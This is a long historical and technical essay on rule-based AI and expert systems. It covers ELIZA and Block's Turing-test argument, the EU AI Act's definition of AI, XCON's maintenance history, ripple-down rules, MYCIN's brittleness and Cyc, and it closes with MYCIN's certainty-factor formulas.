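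Feigenbaum had described the same process eight years earlier without alarm. Gaps in the rules sometimes surprised or frustrated PUFF's expert, as did wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules. Further cases exposed these problems, and the group corrected most of them and tested the result on the 150 new cases. This is a fair reply for a program whose advice a doctor can overrule, but a poor one for missile defense, where nobody could run a realistic test beforehand. Even in medicine, a test of 150 cases will probably miss a mistake that occurs once in 10,000.

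Parnas's argument is a reason not to trust rule-based programs with certain jobs, but the programs may still deserve to be called intelligent. If their rules are inconsistent and incomplete because the experts' own accounts are, then the experts have the same defect, and people call experts intelligent anyway.

### Seeming intelligent

In games, "the AI" usually means whatever controls the characters, and designers judge it by its effect on the player. The ghosts do very well by this standard. Searle thought people naturally talk about machines as if they had minds because tools are extensions of human purposes. People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, for example, but he didn't consider this evidence that the door knows anything.

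The evaluators in the meningitis study judged MYCIN's prescriptions as if doctors had written them, but a doctor using the program would have been unlikely to mistake it for another doctor because its questions were disjointed.

A very simple program can seem intelligent. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes how ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist. It looked for key words in what the user typed and ranked them. Since "father" ranked above "everybody", "My father is afraid of everybody" would produce a question about the user's father. When no key word appeared, the program could turn an earlier remark into a question, and otherwise it used a stock reply. This is close to an if-else ladder, with the stock reply as the final "else". Weizenbaum's secretary nevertheless asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

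ELIZA rarely fooled anyone who was testing it. In the Turing test, a stricter standard, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. Ned Block argued in 1981 that even a perfect performance would not prove that the machine was intelligent. A typist can produce only a finite number of series of sentences in an hour. Block imagined a huge team of programmers listing every series that forms a conversation in which at least one side always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each further sentence from the judge, it picks from the conversations that match everything typed so far, until the hour ends.

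1. This machine can reply sensibly to anything that the judge might type.
2. It only looks up replies that the programmers thought of, so it has "the intelligence of a toaster".
3. Therefore, being able to reply sensibly to anything is not enough for intelligence. It also matters how the machine produces its replies.

Block supported the second step with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves and playing them against the other, so the games are no evidence that Jones is clever.

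Block argued that a program could be intelligent even though people wrote it. If programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even if they owe much of it to their parents. The stored-conversation machine is different because one of its programmers has already thought of every clever pun it makes.

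The guard's eight-line lookup table was a machine of this type. MYCIN was not, because although people wrote all its rules, nobody had worked out each patient's prescription in advance. A ghost also calculates its moves instead of looking them up, though it calculates very little. Block's argument doesn't settle whether MYCIN or the ghost does enough processing to count as intelligent. He claimed only that his machine lacked the richness of processing that intelligence requires, and he admitted that he could not define that richness.

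Block's machine would need too many stored replies to be built for a long conversation. If the judge could choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn, there would be 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible series of remarks after 20 turns. Each would need a stored reply, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) used the physics of storing and transmitting information to calculate how long a conversation such a machine could handle. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber's short account of the result, puts the limit at a few seconds.

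Block can accept this figure because his claim is about what the word "intelligent" means, and an imaginary machine is enough to test that. But Shieber's result matters when judging a real machine. If no machine can store an hour of conversation in advance, one that passes an hour-long test must be doing more than looking up its replies. Like Chapman's block-copying circuit, it must be using some pattern in the situations it meets.

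A game designer can ignore the whole dispute, because a ghost only has to convince the player.

### The AI effect

The Dartmouth standard depends on which tasks people think require intelligence, and those opinions change. Parnas pointed out that arithmetic seemed to need intelligence in the Middle Ages and now seems mechanical. He expected the same to happen to any program once people saw how it worked. The tendency to stop counting a method as artificial intelligence once it becomes familiar is often called the AI effect.

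The if-else ladder came out of McCarthy's work on chess, which was then a typical problem for artificial intelligence. Almost every programming language now has something similar, and using it no longer makes a program count as artificial intelligence. Rule engines like the one behind R1 have also become ordinary business software.

Researchers sometimes complain that the AI effect is unfair because the field loses credit for whatever it gets to work. They have a point when people stop calling a program AI only because its method is old, but learning how something works can be a good reason to think less of it. Anyone who admired Jones's chess should change their mind on learning where the moves came from. Similarly, a player who learns Pinky's rule finds that the ghost was less cunning than it seemed. Someone who examined MYCIN would find several hundred rules of real medical knowledge,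 so there is less reason to stop calling it AI.

Players still call even the simplest rule-based opponents, such as the ghosts in Pac-Man, "the AI", because in games the term refers to the program's role as an opponent, however simple the program is.

### Expert systems and chess programs in European law

In the European Union, what counts as artificial intelligence is also a legal question, because the EU's AI Act applies only to software that meets its definition. Under that definition, which took effect on 2 February 2025, an AI system must run on a machine, have some degree of autonomy, and infer "from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It may keep learning after its release, but doesn't have to.

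Recital 12, an explanatory passage before the articles of the EU AI Act, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It accepts machine learning and methods that infer from encoded knowledge as artificial intelligence. MYCIN seems to fit both the exclusion and the second kind of accepted technique, because people wrote all its rules and it drew inferences from them.

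The European Commission counts expert systems as artificial intelligence in the 29 July 2025 version of its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, which first appeared in February 2025. Its "prominent example" of a knowledge-based system is an early expert system for medical diagnosis, which draws conclusions from a patient's symptoms using rules and facts that experts supplied. This system has enough autonomy to qualify because it can produce a recommendation by itself, even if a person has to type in the information.

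Programs that only carry out fixed, human-written rules, with no learning, reasoning or modeling at any stage, do not count as artificial intelligence. One example is a database search for all customers who bought a certain product last month.

The Commission lists traditional chess programs among the systems that *may* fall outside the definition, on the grounds that all these systems have a limited capacity to analyze patterns and adjust their output.

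This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's treatment of expert systems. A traditional chess program doesn't learn from data, but neither did MYCIN, and the Commission includes search among the knowledge-based techniques. It also mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the medical expert systems that count as AI. In a passage about mathematical optimization, it treats many years of established use as a possible sign that a system does only basic data processing, which comes close to making the AI effect a legal criterion.

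In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties criticised the European Commission's guidelines as unclear, and the chess example supports this criticism. The guidelines are not binding, however. The Commission wants people to assess each system individually, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

The Commission's definition mostly separates if-else ladders from inference engines. The guard's ladder and the ghosts would probably fall outside it because they only carry out rules. The planner in *F.E.A.R.* fits the definition better because it reasoned from encoded knowledge. The scripts of *Age of Empires II* are harder to place because they are somewhere between a ladder and an expert system.

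The Act matters very little for these games because it imposes no requirements on the vast majority of AI systems. It could matter more for a modern version of MYCIN, since the Act has much stricter rules for high-risk systems, which can include medical devices.

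## Where hand-written rules fail

Hand-written rules can fail even when every fact about a case is certain. The expert may know something important but never mention it, so nobody writes the rule, a problem that builders of expert systems called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Rules also need upkeep, because one that was correct when written may be wrong a year later if the products, drugs or procedures it describes have changed. Even a program whose rules are complete and current may give bad advice on a case outside its field, usually without warning, a failure researchers call brittleness.

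These failures need different remedies. More interviews with the expert may uncover a missing rule, but they can't stop a new product from making that rule obsolete, so the rules also need updates. Neither interviews nor updates help much with a case that nobody anticipated.

### What experts leave out

R1 had twice as many rules for special situations as for its basic task. The special-situation rules came mostly from mistakes that Digital's experts noticed. McDermott found that one mistake usually led to several new rules. One rule corrected the mistake, and the others covered related situations that the mistake reminded the expert of.

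The experts do not seem to have been withholding knowledge, because they also misjudged when they had finished explaining it. They swore they had explained everything relevant to two of R1's subtasks, so McDermott wrote those as ordinary Lisp procedures instead of rules. The experts were wrong, and the next version of R1 replaced the procedures with about 25 rules.

More gaps appeared once Digital was using the program. After the test on 50 orders, people at the company expected R1 to configure at least 90% of orders correctly before long. But from May to December 1980, the staff who supervised it filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports divided fairly evenly among five causes: an incorrect rule, a missing rule, a wrong component description, an error in R1's input data, and confusion by the person reporting. If each report had a single cause, the rules were at fault in about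 16% of orders, and either the rules or the component descriptions in about 24%. R1 therefore fell short of the expected 90%, but its error rate was lower than 40%.

Schoen, Smith and Buchanan (1988) considered acquiring knowledge the central problem in designing expert systems, and one that lasts as long as the system does. Knowledge of the field changes, and people want the system to cover more of it. Both happened with R1, an expert system that Digital called XCON.

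### XCON grows

Between June and December 1980, the program grew from about 500 rules to about 850. Only about 100 of the new rules added knowledge that the problem reports had shown was missing. Another 100 or so let it lay out the equipment in a customer's room, and 100 more let it follow special instructions for customers who ordered many similar systems.

The other 50 came from a complaint that surprised McDermott. About a fifth of orders lacked some necessary component, and R1 added whatever was missing, which was one of the main reasons for building it. But a factory that received an incomplete order assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so R1's diagrams for these orders were useless for assembly. McDermott and two colleagues changed the program to configure each incomplete order a second time without the additions. The work took less than a month of one person's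 time and left the existing rules almost untouched, which is good evidence that rules are easy to add.

R1's rules were harder to read than to write. The program had 500 rules in June 1980, after McDermott's group rewrote a version with about 750 because it had become repetitive and roundabout. The rewrite removed about 100 rules that tested whether a subtask was finished and 50 that looked up component data, and added 50 for other purposes. The group eliminated another 150 by finding duplicates, simpler methods, or general rules that could each replace several. McDermott concluded that a program like this has to grow piece by piece, that such growth tends to make it convoluted, and that R1 would probably need more than one rewrite.

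Rule counts for the following years come from three sources. Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an article based on a 1983 conference talk, describes the program from inside Digital. KubeDojo's online history, *The Rule-Based Fortune*, summarizes a 1984 paper by McDermott and Digital's Judith Bachant. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the count after seven years of growth.

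| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after the rewrite | about 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | McDermott |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| 1983 talk, later edited | 2,500 | Polit |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The two figures for 1983 don't fit together well, perhaps because the program was growing fast or because people counted different parts of it, but the trend is clear. By November 1983 XCON also had about 5,500 component descriptions, up from 420 in 1979.

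According to Soloway and colleagues, about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, an average of roughly 12 per working day. They considered the system's performance satisfactory but found the system increasingly difficult to change.

### Why adding a rule got harder

Adding a new rule can cause errors even when the rule is true. *A Modifiable Approach to Expert Systems Development*, a 1987 technical report from the University of Maryland, lists the usual complaints about large rule-based programs, including rules that become eligible when they shouldn't and rules that fire in an unpredictable or incorrect order. It attributes these problems to the way the programs control which rule runs next. In a program with 50 rules, a programmer can check by eye whether a new one will compete with the others, but this is hopeless with 6,200. Conflict resolution, which chooses among the eligible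 rules, may then pick the wrong one without anyone noticing until a bad configuration turns up.

Bottaci (1985), in a thesis at Brunel University, questioned whether rules deserve their reputation for being easy to modify. He argued that rules are easy to extend only if the knowledge in them is suitably organized, and that other ways of representing knowledge are just as easy to extend under the same condition.

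In response, Digital developed a new rule language called RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit") and began rewriting XCON in it. In OPS5, a programmer could give a rule any combination of conditions, including some that served only to make it fire before or after another rule. RIME made programmers state each rule's job. Within a subtask, some rules proposed next steps, others rejected bad proposals, and others carried out the chosen step or checked whether the subtask was complete. A programmer who wanted to forbid a certain cable, for example, would know to look among the rules that rejected proposals.

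Clancey had similarly separated NEOMYCIN's strategy from its medical knowledge. But the 1987 paper assessed the new XCON's potential while Digital was still writing the program, so it can't show how much work the change eventually saved.

### What XCON cost and saved

Upkeep also took a lot of people. In 1980 Digital planned a group of 12 for XCON, including five to work on the rules. According to Polit, the group needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could take over the program. Digital later set up a 14-week training course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, though he gave no figure.

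Popular accounts are more definite about the savings, but they disagree. *Time*'s *Putting Knowledge to Work* put them at $25 million a year, while Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence gives $40 million a year by 1986. *Time* is not very reliable on XCON in other respects. It says the program started work in 1981, a year after it actually did, and that it helped salesmen choose parts, which was the job of a related program called XSEL. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a page of lecture notes, repeats the $25 million figure and adds that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy. If that is right, XCON had improved a great deal since 1980, though the percentage depends on what counts as a mistake.

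Even the lower figure would have paid for a far larger group than the one Digital planned, so XCON was probably worth its upkeep. Few other companies were in the same position. Upkeep depends mainly on how often the products change, while savings depend on how many orders the program handles. A company with Digital's variety of products and a tenth of its orders would have had nearly the same rules to maintain for about a tenth of the savings.

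### Ripple-down rules

Paul Compton and his colleagues in Sydney tried another approach to maintaining expert systems. In the 1980s they had maintained one that interpreted thyroid tests, and they noticed that experts rarely explain how they reach a conclusion. Instead, experts justify it against some alternative. An expert can usually give a reason why one patient's report should differ from another's.

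Their method, called ripple-down rules, asks for nothing more than that. Suppose a laboratory's program has the rule "if thyroid-stimulating hormone is high, report an underactive thyroid", which a pathologist wrote because of patient A. Patient B also has a high level, but B already takes thyroid tablets, and the pathologist would prefer to say that the dose may be too low. The program shows the two cases together and asks for a difference. The pathologist picks the tablets, and the program attaches an exception to the rule that made the mistake:

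- If thyroid-stimulating hormone is high, report an underactive thyroid,
  - except that if the patient takes thyroid tablets, report that the dose may be too low.

The program checks the exception only when the rule above it applies, so the exception can't interfere with rules about the liver or the kidneys. Patient A's report stays the same because A doesn't take the tablets. The pathologist can therefore add the exception without reading any other rule. If the exception turns out to be wrong for a later patient, the pathologist can add an exception to it.

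This brings back the fixed order of a ladder, but no designer has to work out the order, because each exception goes where the mistake occurred.

The best-known example is PEIRS, a program that added comments to chemical pathology reports. *Beyond Black-Box AI* (Kang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that PEIRS had about 950 rules, which pathologists rather than programmers added step by step and maintained. Byeong Ho Kang, who co-wrote the paper, helped to develop a later form of ripple-down rules. R1's rules, by contrast, needed maintainers with about three months of practice in OPS5.

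PEIRS shows that experts can maintain a fairly large set of rules themselves, though pathology is a favorable field for it. Each report is a separate case, and a specialist who reads the comments anyway will notice the bad ones. The method also has drawbacks. An exception applies only under one rule, so the pathologist may have to enter the same knowledge in several places. The method also protects only the stored cases, such as patient A's, from unintended changes. If the old rule gave the right comment for another patient who takes thyroid tablets, the exception will change that comment too.

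### MYCIN and the cholera patient

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), McCarthy described how MYCIN would fail outside its field. If a doctor told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably be dead long before the two weeks were over. Cholera kills by dehydration, sometimes within a day, and the urgent treatment is to replace the lost fluid.

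MYCIN applied its rules correctly here. It searched for an antibiotic that works against the organism and found one, but it had no rules about dehydration or about how quickly a disease can kill compared with how quickly a drug can cure it.

McCarthy's cholera example is a little unfair to MYCIN as a tool, since its builders meant it for blood infections and meningitis, and McCarthy accepted that a doctor would know to treat the diarrhea. But MYCIN would present its cholera advice exactly as it presented good advice. A human specialist in blood infections would at least say that cholera was outside their field.

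MYCIN's designers knew their method had such limits. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, they recommend it for problems in a "closed world", where a reasonably small vocabulary covers everything that can come up. They also say it suits a single snapshot of the facts better than a situation that has to be watched as it changes. Treating a cholera patient is a poor fit because it can involve facts outside that vocabulary and the patient's condition has to be followed over time.

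Builders of expert systems seldom included the principles behind the rules, such as how the body loses and absorbs water, though these might have made the programs less brittle. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) explains that programs that reasoned from first principles took such small steps that they were usually too slow for real problems, and only researchers used them. Practical expert systems relied on ready-made tactics instead, often with no statement of where their knowledge ended.

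### Why nobody can list all the exceptions

McCarthy thought it was impossible to add a rule for every exception, even for simple actions. For example, a rowboat can be used to cross a river only if it has oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Someone can always think of another condition, such as that the boat doesn't leak. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

The rules in Diagnose, the mechanic's program, also have exceptions. It concludes that the battery is flat if the engine does not turn and the headlights are dim. But a corroded cable could cause both, or the engine might have seized while mud covered the headlights. These exceptions have exceptions too, since a car with a corroded cable can also have a flat battery. Nobody could finish listing them all, and even a partial list could make the program impractical to use. A program that works backward may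 have to ask about each condition in a rule, so if a rule had 100 exceptions, the program might ask the mechanic 100 questions before it recommended charging the battery.

McCarthy's remedy was to let a program assume that things are normal unless it has some reason to think otherwise. Diagnose would then become:

engine does not turn ∧ headlights dim ∧ ¬abnormal → battery flat

Here ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The program treats "abnormal" as false unless another rule makes it true. Someone who thinks of corroded cables can add "if a cable is corroded, the case is abnormal" without changing Diagnose. The program can reach its conclusion without checking the cables, but it withdraws that conclusion if the mechanic later mentions corrosion. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels something already proved.

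This avoids the endless questions, but somebody still has to write the rules that define what counts as abnormal. A version of MYCIN that assumed normality would have made the same assumption about the cholera patient.

### Cyc

In 1984 Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, to record the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked. This included facts that reference books leave out because every reader knows them, such as that people stay dead once they have died. The aim was to let an expert system fall back on general knowledge at the edge of its specialty, as a person does. The title of a 1986 paper by Lenat, Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd names two problems that the project was meant to overcome, "brittleness and knowledge acquisition bottlenecks."

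Cyc's builders had trouble keeping its knowledge consistent. Vampires do not exist, but Dracula is a vampire, and a program that stores both statements without qualification can derive a contradiction. The builders therefore divided Cyc's knowledge into contexts, so that a statement could be true within a novel and false outside it.

Lenat estimated in 1986 that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules. By 2017, its company counted about 24.5 million rules and other statements, roughly a hundred times as many, though the two figures may not count the same things. Cyc has had commercial users, but it never became the common foundation for expert systems that Lenat had planned. It was meant to make such systems less brittle, but people had to enter its knowledge by hand, which made the acquisition bottleneck much larger. Instead of asking a few specialists about computer cabinets, the builders had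 to work out the everyday knowledge that people share about every subject.

### The commercial decline

Companies invested heavily in expert systems in the 1980s, but by the mid-1990s the term had mostly dropped out of business use. One explanation is that expert systems failed because they couldn't do what their sellers had promised. Another is that they succeeded so well that rules became a normal part of business software and no longer needed a special name.

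Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, notes that the market turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller than the $4 billion forecasters had predicted, and that many expert-system vendors failed or had to reorganize. Some of what they offered was limited. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry commentator recalls that the standard demonstration from Teknowledge, a leading vendor, was a wine adviser with about 40 rules. The commentator also remembers a man from United Airlines telling a small conference in 1984 that a pricing system the airline had built for itself was earning more than $100 million a year. The commentator assumed he had misspoken, but others present took him seriously.

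Customers lost interest at different times. *Expert Systems Strategies*, a trade newsletter, reported that companies using expert systems had grown steadily more confident over three years. Most of their computing departments remained skeptical, but the newsletter thought that versions for ordinary mainframes were helping. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, nearly all in papers from 1986 or later. However, people rarely publish papers about systems they have given up on. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organizations, found that they used the technology very little, and often for routine work.

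Gill's own study is more informative because he followed up on commercial systems from the early and mid-1980s. Between 1987 and 1992, most fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. The most important causes Gill found for the failures were that users didn't accept the system, the company couldn't keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organization's priorities changed. Technical or economic problems did not seem to explain them.

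These results fit neither account well. Most of Gill's systems went out of use, when they should have survived under another name if expert systems had simply become ordinary software. On the whole they also met their technical targets, which they should have missed if the technology had not worked. Gill classes the causes as managerial, but losing the developers and mishandling the move to maintenance are upkeep problems. If only three people understand a program's rules, the program is at risk when two of them leave. McDermott's convoluted rules and Digital's year of training suggest that this risk came partly from the technology.

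It is probably fairest to say that expert systems failed as a separate kind of product, which specialist companies sold with large promises, while if-then rules survived as a technique. A survival rate of one-third would be easier to judge with a comparable figure for other business software of the time, much of which companies also abandoned.

### Rules in use today

Rule engines are now part of larger business systems, where they apply rules about prices, discounts or who qualifies for a loan. The open-source project Apache KIE maintains one such engine, Drools, whose matching method descends from Rete. Hand-written rules suit these jobs because the company makes the rules itself. Nobody has to extract a discount policy from an expert who can't put it into words, and the only exceptions are those the company allows.

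Hospitals use rules for a harder job, warning doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations when they prescribe electronically. In a 2020 review, Tahmina Nasrin Poly and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of these alerts, depending on the study. Many of the overrides were appropriate. A warning about two drugs may be true in general but pointless for a patient who has taken both for years under supervision, which is another example of the qualification problem. The rule could include that exception, but there would be many others. Leaving out an important warning is also worse than showing an unnecessary one, so the systems show many alerts and doctors get used to dismissing them.

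Upkeep also remains a problem. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had a rule that reminded doctors to test the thyroid of patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage it. The medical knowledge in the rule stayed correct, but in 2009 the hospital changed the drug's internal code number and nobody updated the rule. It kept working for patients whose records still had the old code, so the reminders dwindled instead of stopping all at once. Nobody noticed for more than three years, as Adam Wright and colleagues reported in 2016.

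Kang and colleagues still want to keep rules in medicine, combined with newer methods. In one of their examples, a rule engine checks a patient's blood markers, memory score and brain scan and concludes that Alzheimer's disease is probable. A language model then drafts a plan for further tests and treatment. A more ambitious version would adjust its own thresholds every three months based on patients' later diagnoses, and doctors could overrule it.

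## Attaching degrees of certainty to rules

A rule can be correct, up to date and right for the patient, and still not give a definite answer. Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, the doctors who gave MYCIN's programmers their first rules, rarely claimed that a finding proved anything. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, they used phrases such as "suggests" or "lends credence to". Several of their rules might apply to the same patient and favor different bacteria, so the program needed a way to weigh them.

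The group first planned to use probabilities, as most programs for medical diagnosis did. These programs relied on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, but the numbers it requires were hard to obtain. Twenty yes-or-no findings have more than a million combinations, and Bayes' rule requires the probability of the patient's combination for each of MYCIN's 120 organisms. If the findings are independent for any given organism, 20 probabilities per organism are enough, or 2,400 in total. But that assumption is often false, and hospitals seldom had the data for even the smaller number. Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, considered the number of estimates unmanageable for most realistic problems even when independence is assumed.

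The designers also disliked what a probability implies about the opposite conclusion. One of MYCIN's rules gives 0.7 for streptococcus if the organism is gram-positive, round and grows in chains. Read as a probability, this implies a 0.3 probability that the organism is *not* streptococcus, and the designers did not want evidence that partly supported a hypothesis to count against it as well. This is a weak objection to probability, because if the chance of some other organism had been 0.9 before the test, a fall to 0.3 would hardly count as evidence for another organism. But the objection shows that the designers wanted a number for how much the evidence changed a doctor's belief, not for how strong the belief was afterward.

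### Measures of belief and disbelief

Write P(h) for the prior probability of a hypothesis h, and P(h|e) for its probability given the evidence e. If the evidence makes the hypothesis more probable, its *measure of belief* is

MB = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

and its *measure of disbelief*, MD, is 0. If the evidence makes the hypothesis less probable, MB is 0 and

MD = (P(h) − P(h|e)) / P(h)

The certainty factor is the difference between the two:

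CF = MB − MD

MB is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes, and MD is the share of the existing belief that it removes. The guard who heard a noise from the next room started with a probability of 0.2 that the player was there and ended with 0.67. The noise therefore removed 0.47 of the 0.8 of doubt, for a certainty factor of about 0.58. The player is there on only 4 of the 76 occasions without a noise, a probability of about 0.05, so silence has a certainty factor of about −0.74.

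For most of MYCIN's rules, the expert chose a certainty factor without calculating it. A few factors, such as those linking a patient's age to the cause of meningitis, came from published statistics.

### From conditions to a conclusion

MYCIN stored a certainty factor with each fact about the patient as well as with each rule. In Shortliffe's example, a version of the rule that assigns an organism to the Enterobacteriaceae has a strength of 0.8. Suppose the certainty factors are 1.0 that the gram stain is negative, 0.8 that the organism is a rod, and 0.6 that it is aerobic. All three conditions have to hold, so MYCIN takes the lowest number, 0.6, as the certainty of the whole premise. It then multiplies this by the strength of the rule, which gives the conclusion a certainty of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Where a condition offers alternatives, MYCIN takes the highest number among them.

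If two rules support the same conclusion with certainty factors X and Y, MYCIN combines them with the formula

X + Y(1 − X)

Suppose another rule also supports the Enterobacteriaceae, with a certainty of 0.3. The existing 0.48 leaves 0.52 of doubt, and the new rule removes three-tenths of that, so the total is 0.48 + 0.3 × 0.52, or about 0.64. Applying the rules in the reverse order gives the same result. When Rule 084 raised *E. coli* from 0.47 to 0.55, it must have supported it with a certainty of about 0.15.

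The program treated anything with a certainty of 0.2 or below as not known. If the evidence that the organism was aerobic had been only 0.2, the rule would have failed and contributed nothing, whereas at 0.21 it would have contributed about 0.17. Shortliffe chose the cutoff by trial. It kept the program from asking the doctor a string of questions in pursuit of rules that could barely affect the result.

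The formula has an awkward effect on rules with alternative conditions. MYCIN's designers encouraged rule writers to split "if A or B or C, then D" into three rules, which makes no difference if the conclusion is certain. But suppose the strength is 0.5 and all three conditions are definitely true. A single rule gives D a certainty factor of 0.5, while three separate rules give it 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. An expert who had 0.5 in mind for the whole statement would be surprised to get 0.875. The designers knew about the problem and could easily have fixed it, but never found a clear need to.

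### One contrary rule against eight

In the original version, MYCIN kept two running totals for each hypothesis, one for belief and one for disbelief, and subtracted the second from the first. Eight supporting rules with strengths of around 0.6 bring the first total to about 0.999. If one contrary rule then succeeds with a strength of 0.8, the result is

0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199

The difference between belief and disbelief was below the cutoff, so MYCIN treated a hypothesis with eight rules in its favor as unknown. More supporting rules could not have raised the difference above 0.2, because the belief total can never exceed 1 and the disbelief was 0.8. This way of combining evidence occasionally led MYCIN to wrong conclusions.

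Bill van Melle, a member of the group, changed the formula, and from about 1977 MYCIN used the new version. When one certainty factor is positive and the other negative, the program now divided their sum by a number that depends on the weaker of the two:

(X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|))

The bars mean that the formula ignores the minus sign. For the eight rules and the contrary one, the result is 0.199/0.2, or just over 0.99. The result stays low when the evidence is nearly balanced, as with 0.55 and −0.5, which give 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The new formula also let MYCIN store a single number for each hypothesis instead of two totals.

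Another known flaw that stayed in the program was that weak evidence accumulated quickly under the formula for supporting rules. Ten rules of strength 0.3, for example, produced a total of 0.97. The designers thought some fields would need a formula that grew more slowly, but the flaw never caused serious trouble with infections.

### What the numbers meant to the people who chose them

In February 1976 the group argued by email about the strengths Victor Yu was assigning to the new meningitis rules. Many of these rules concerned small clinical signs, and Yu had worked out a scale for them that started at 0.05 and rose in steps of 0.05. He expected several weak signs to add up to more than 0.2.

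William Clancey objected that nobody had a reliable sense of the difference between 0.05 and 0.1. He also doubted that an expert could set such numbers one rule at a time. Two weak signs might reinforce each other, but another two with the same numbers might make no medical sense together. A doctor who saw that second pair would stop and ask what was going on. Clancey wanted to put signs that belonged together in one rule. Yu replied that the signs were independent and that combining them would have required many more rules. Jan Aikins, another member of the group, worried about defining the numbers too precisely, because specialists on the East Coast would then have something definite to disagree with.

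A certainty factor could also reflect more than the strength of the evidence. The rule about burned patients favored *Pseudomonas* over other organisms that infect burns, partly because *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The rule's certainty factor therefore included a judgement about the danger of leaving *Pseudomonas* untreated. A low number could also reflect the expert's doubt about the rule. An expert might choose 0.2 because they were confident that the evidence was weak, or because they suspected that it was strong but were not sure.

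Experts often gave something close to P(h|e), the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence, when the formulas needed a measure of how much the evidence changed that probability. The two are nearly equal if the hypothesis was very improbable before the evidence, and the designers defended the method on this ground, since any one of 120 organisms is improbable before the tests. The defense doesn't work for yes-or-no facts, where one of the answers must start with a probability of at least 0.5. A rule's number is also supposed to stay the same whatever else the doctor knows. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* points out that if this number is P(h|e), nothing else the doctor knows can affect the probability.

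### Rounding the numbers

In 1979, Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact rule strengths mattered. They reran the ten cases from the blinded evaluation of MYCIN's meningitis advice, rounding the strengths to coarser and coarser scales. On a scale with three intervals, for example, every strength became 0, 0.333, 0.666 or 1.

| Intervals in the scale | Cases with the same list of organisms, out of 10 | Cases with the same therapy, out of 10 |
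|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 |

With three intervals, nine of the ten cases kept the same therapy, and five of those also kept the same list of organisms. With two intervals, seven cases kept the same therapy, although nine of the ten lists changed.

Part of the explanation is that MYCIN's chains of rules were short and their conditions often held with a certainty of 1, so errors had little chance to multiply. For most facts, only one rule succeeded, so MYCIN didn't need the combining formula. The recommended therapy changed even less than the list of organisms because a single antibiotic works against many kinds of bacteria.

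The difficulty of the test also depends on the scale. Apart from 1, the most common strengths in MYCIN's rules were around 0.8 and 0.2. Rounding to ten or five intervals leaves both unchanged, so the first two lines of the table are a mild test. With two intervals, 0.8 becomes 1 and 0.2 becomes 0, which turns strong suggestions into certainties and removes weak ones. Seven therapies still stayed the same, which is the most impressive result in the table.

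Yu had insisted in 1976 that the meningitis rules were sensitive to their certainty factors. But rounding the factors to tenths, which erased his steps of 0.05, changed only one list of organisms and no therapies, so his finer distinctions made little difference in these ten cases. Clancey and Cooper changed only the strengths of the rules, not the formula for combining them, so they did not test whether the formula was right.

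### Adams's objection

J. Barclay Adams, of Massachusetts General Hospital, published an analysis of certainty factors in 1976. He showed that ranking hypotheses by certainty factor can put the less probable one first:

| | Prior probability | Probability given the evidence | Certainty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second hypothesis | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

The evidence removes half of the doubt about the first hypothesis (0.1 out of 0.2) and three-quarters of the doubt about the second (0.6 out of 0.8), so the second gets the higher certainty factor even though the first is still more probable.

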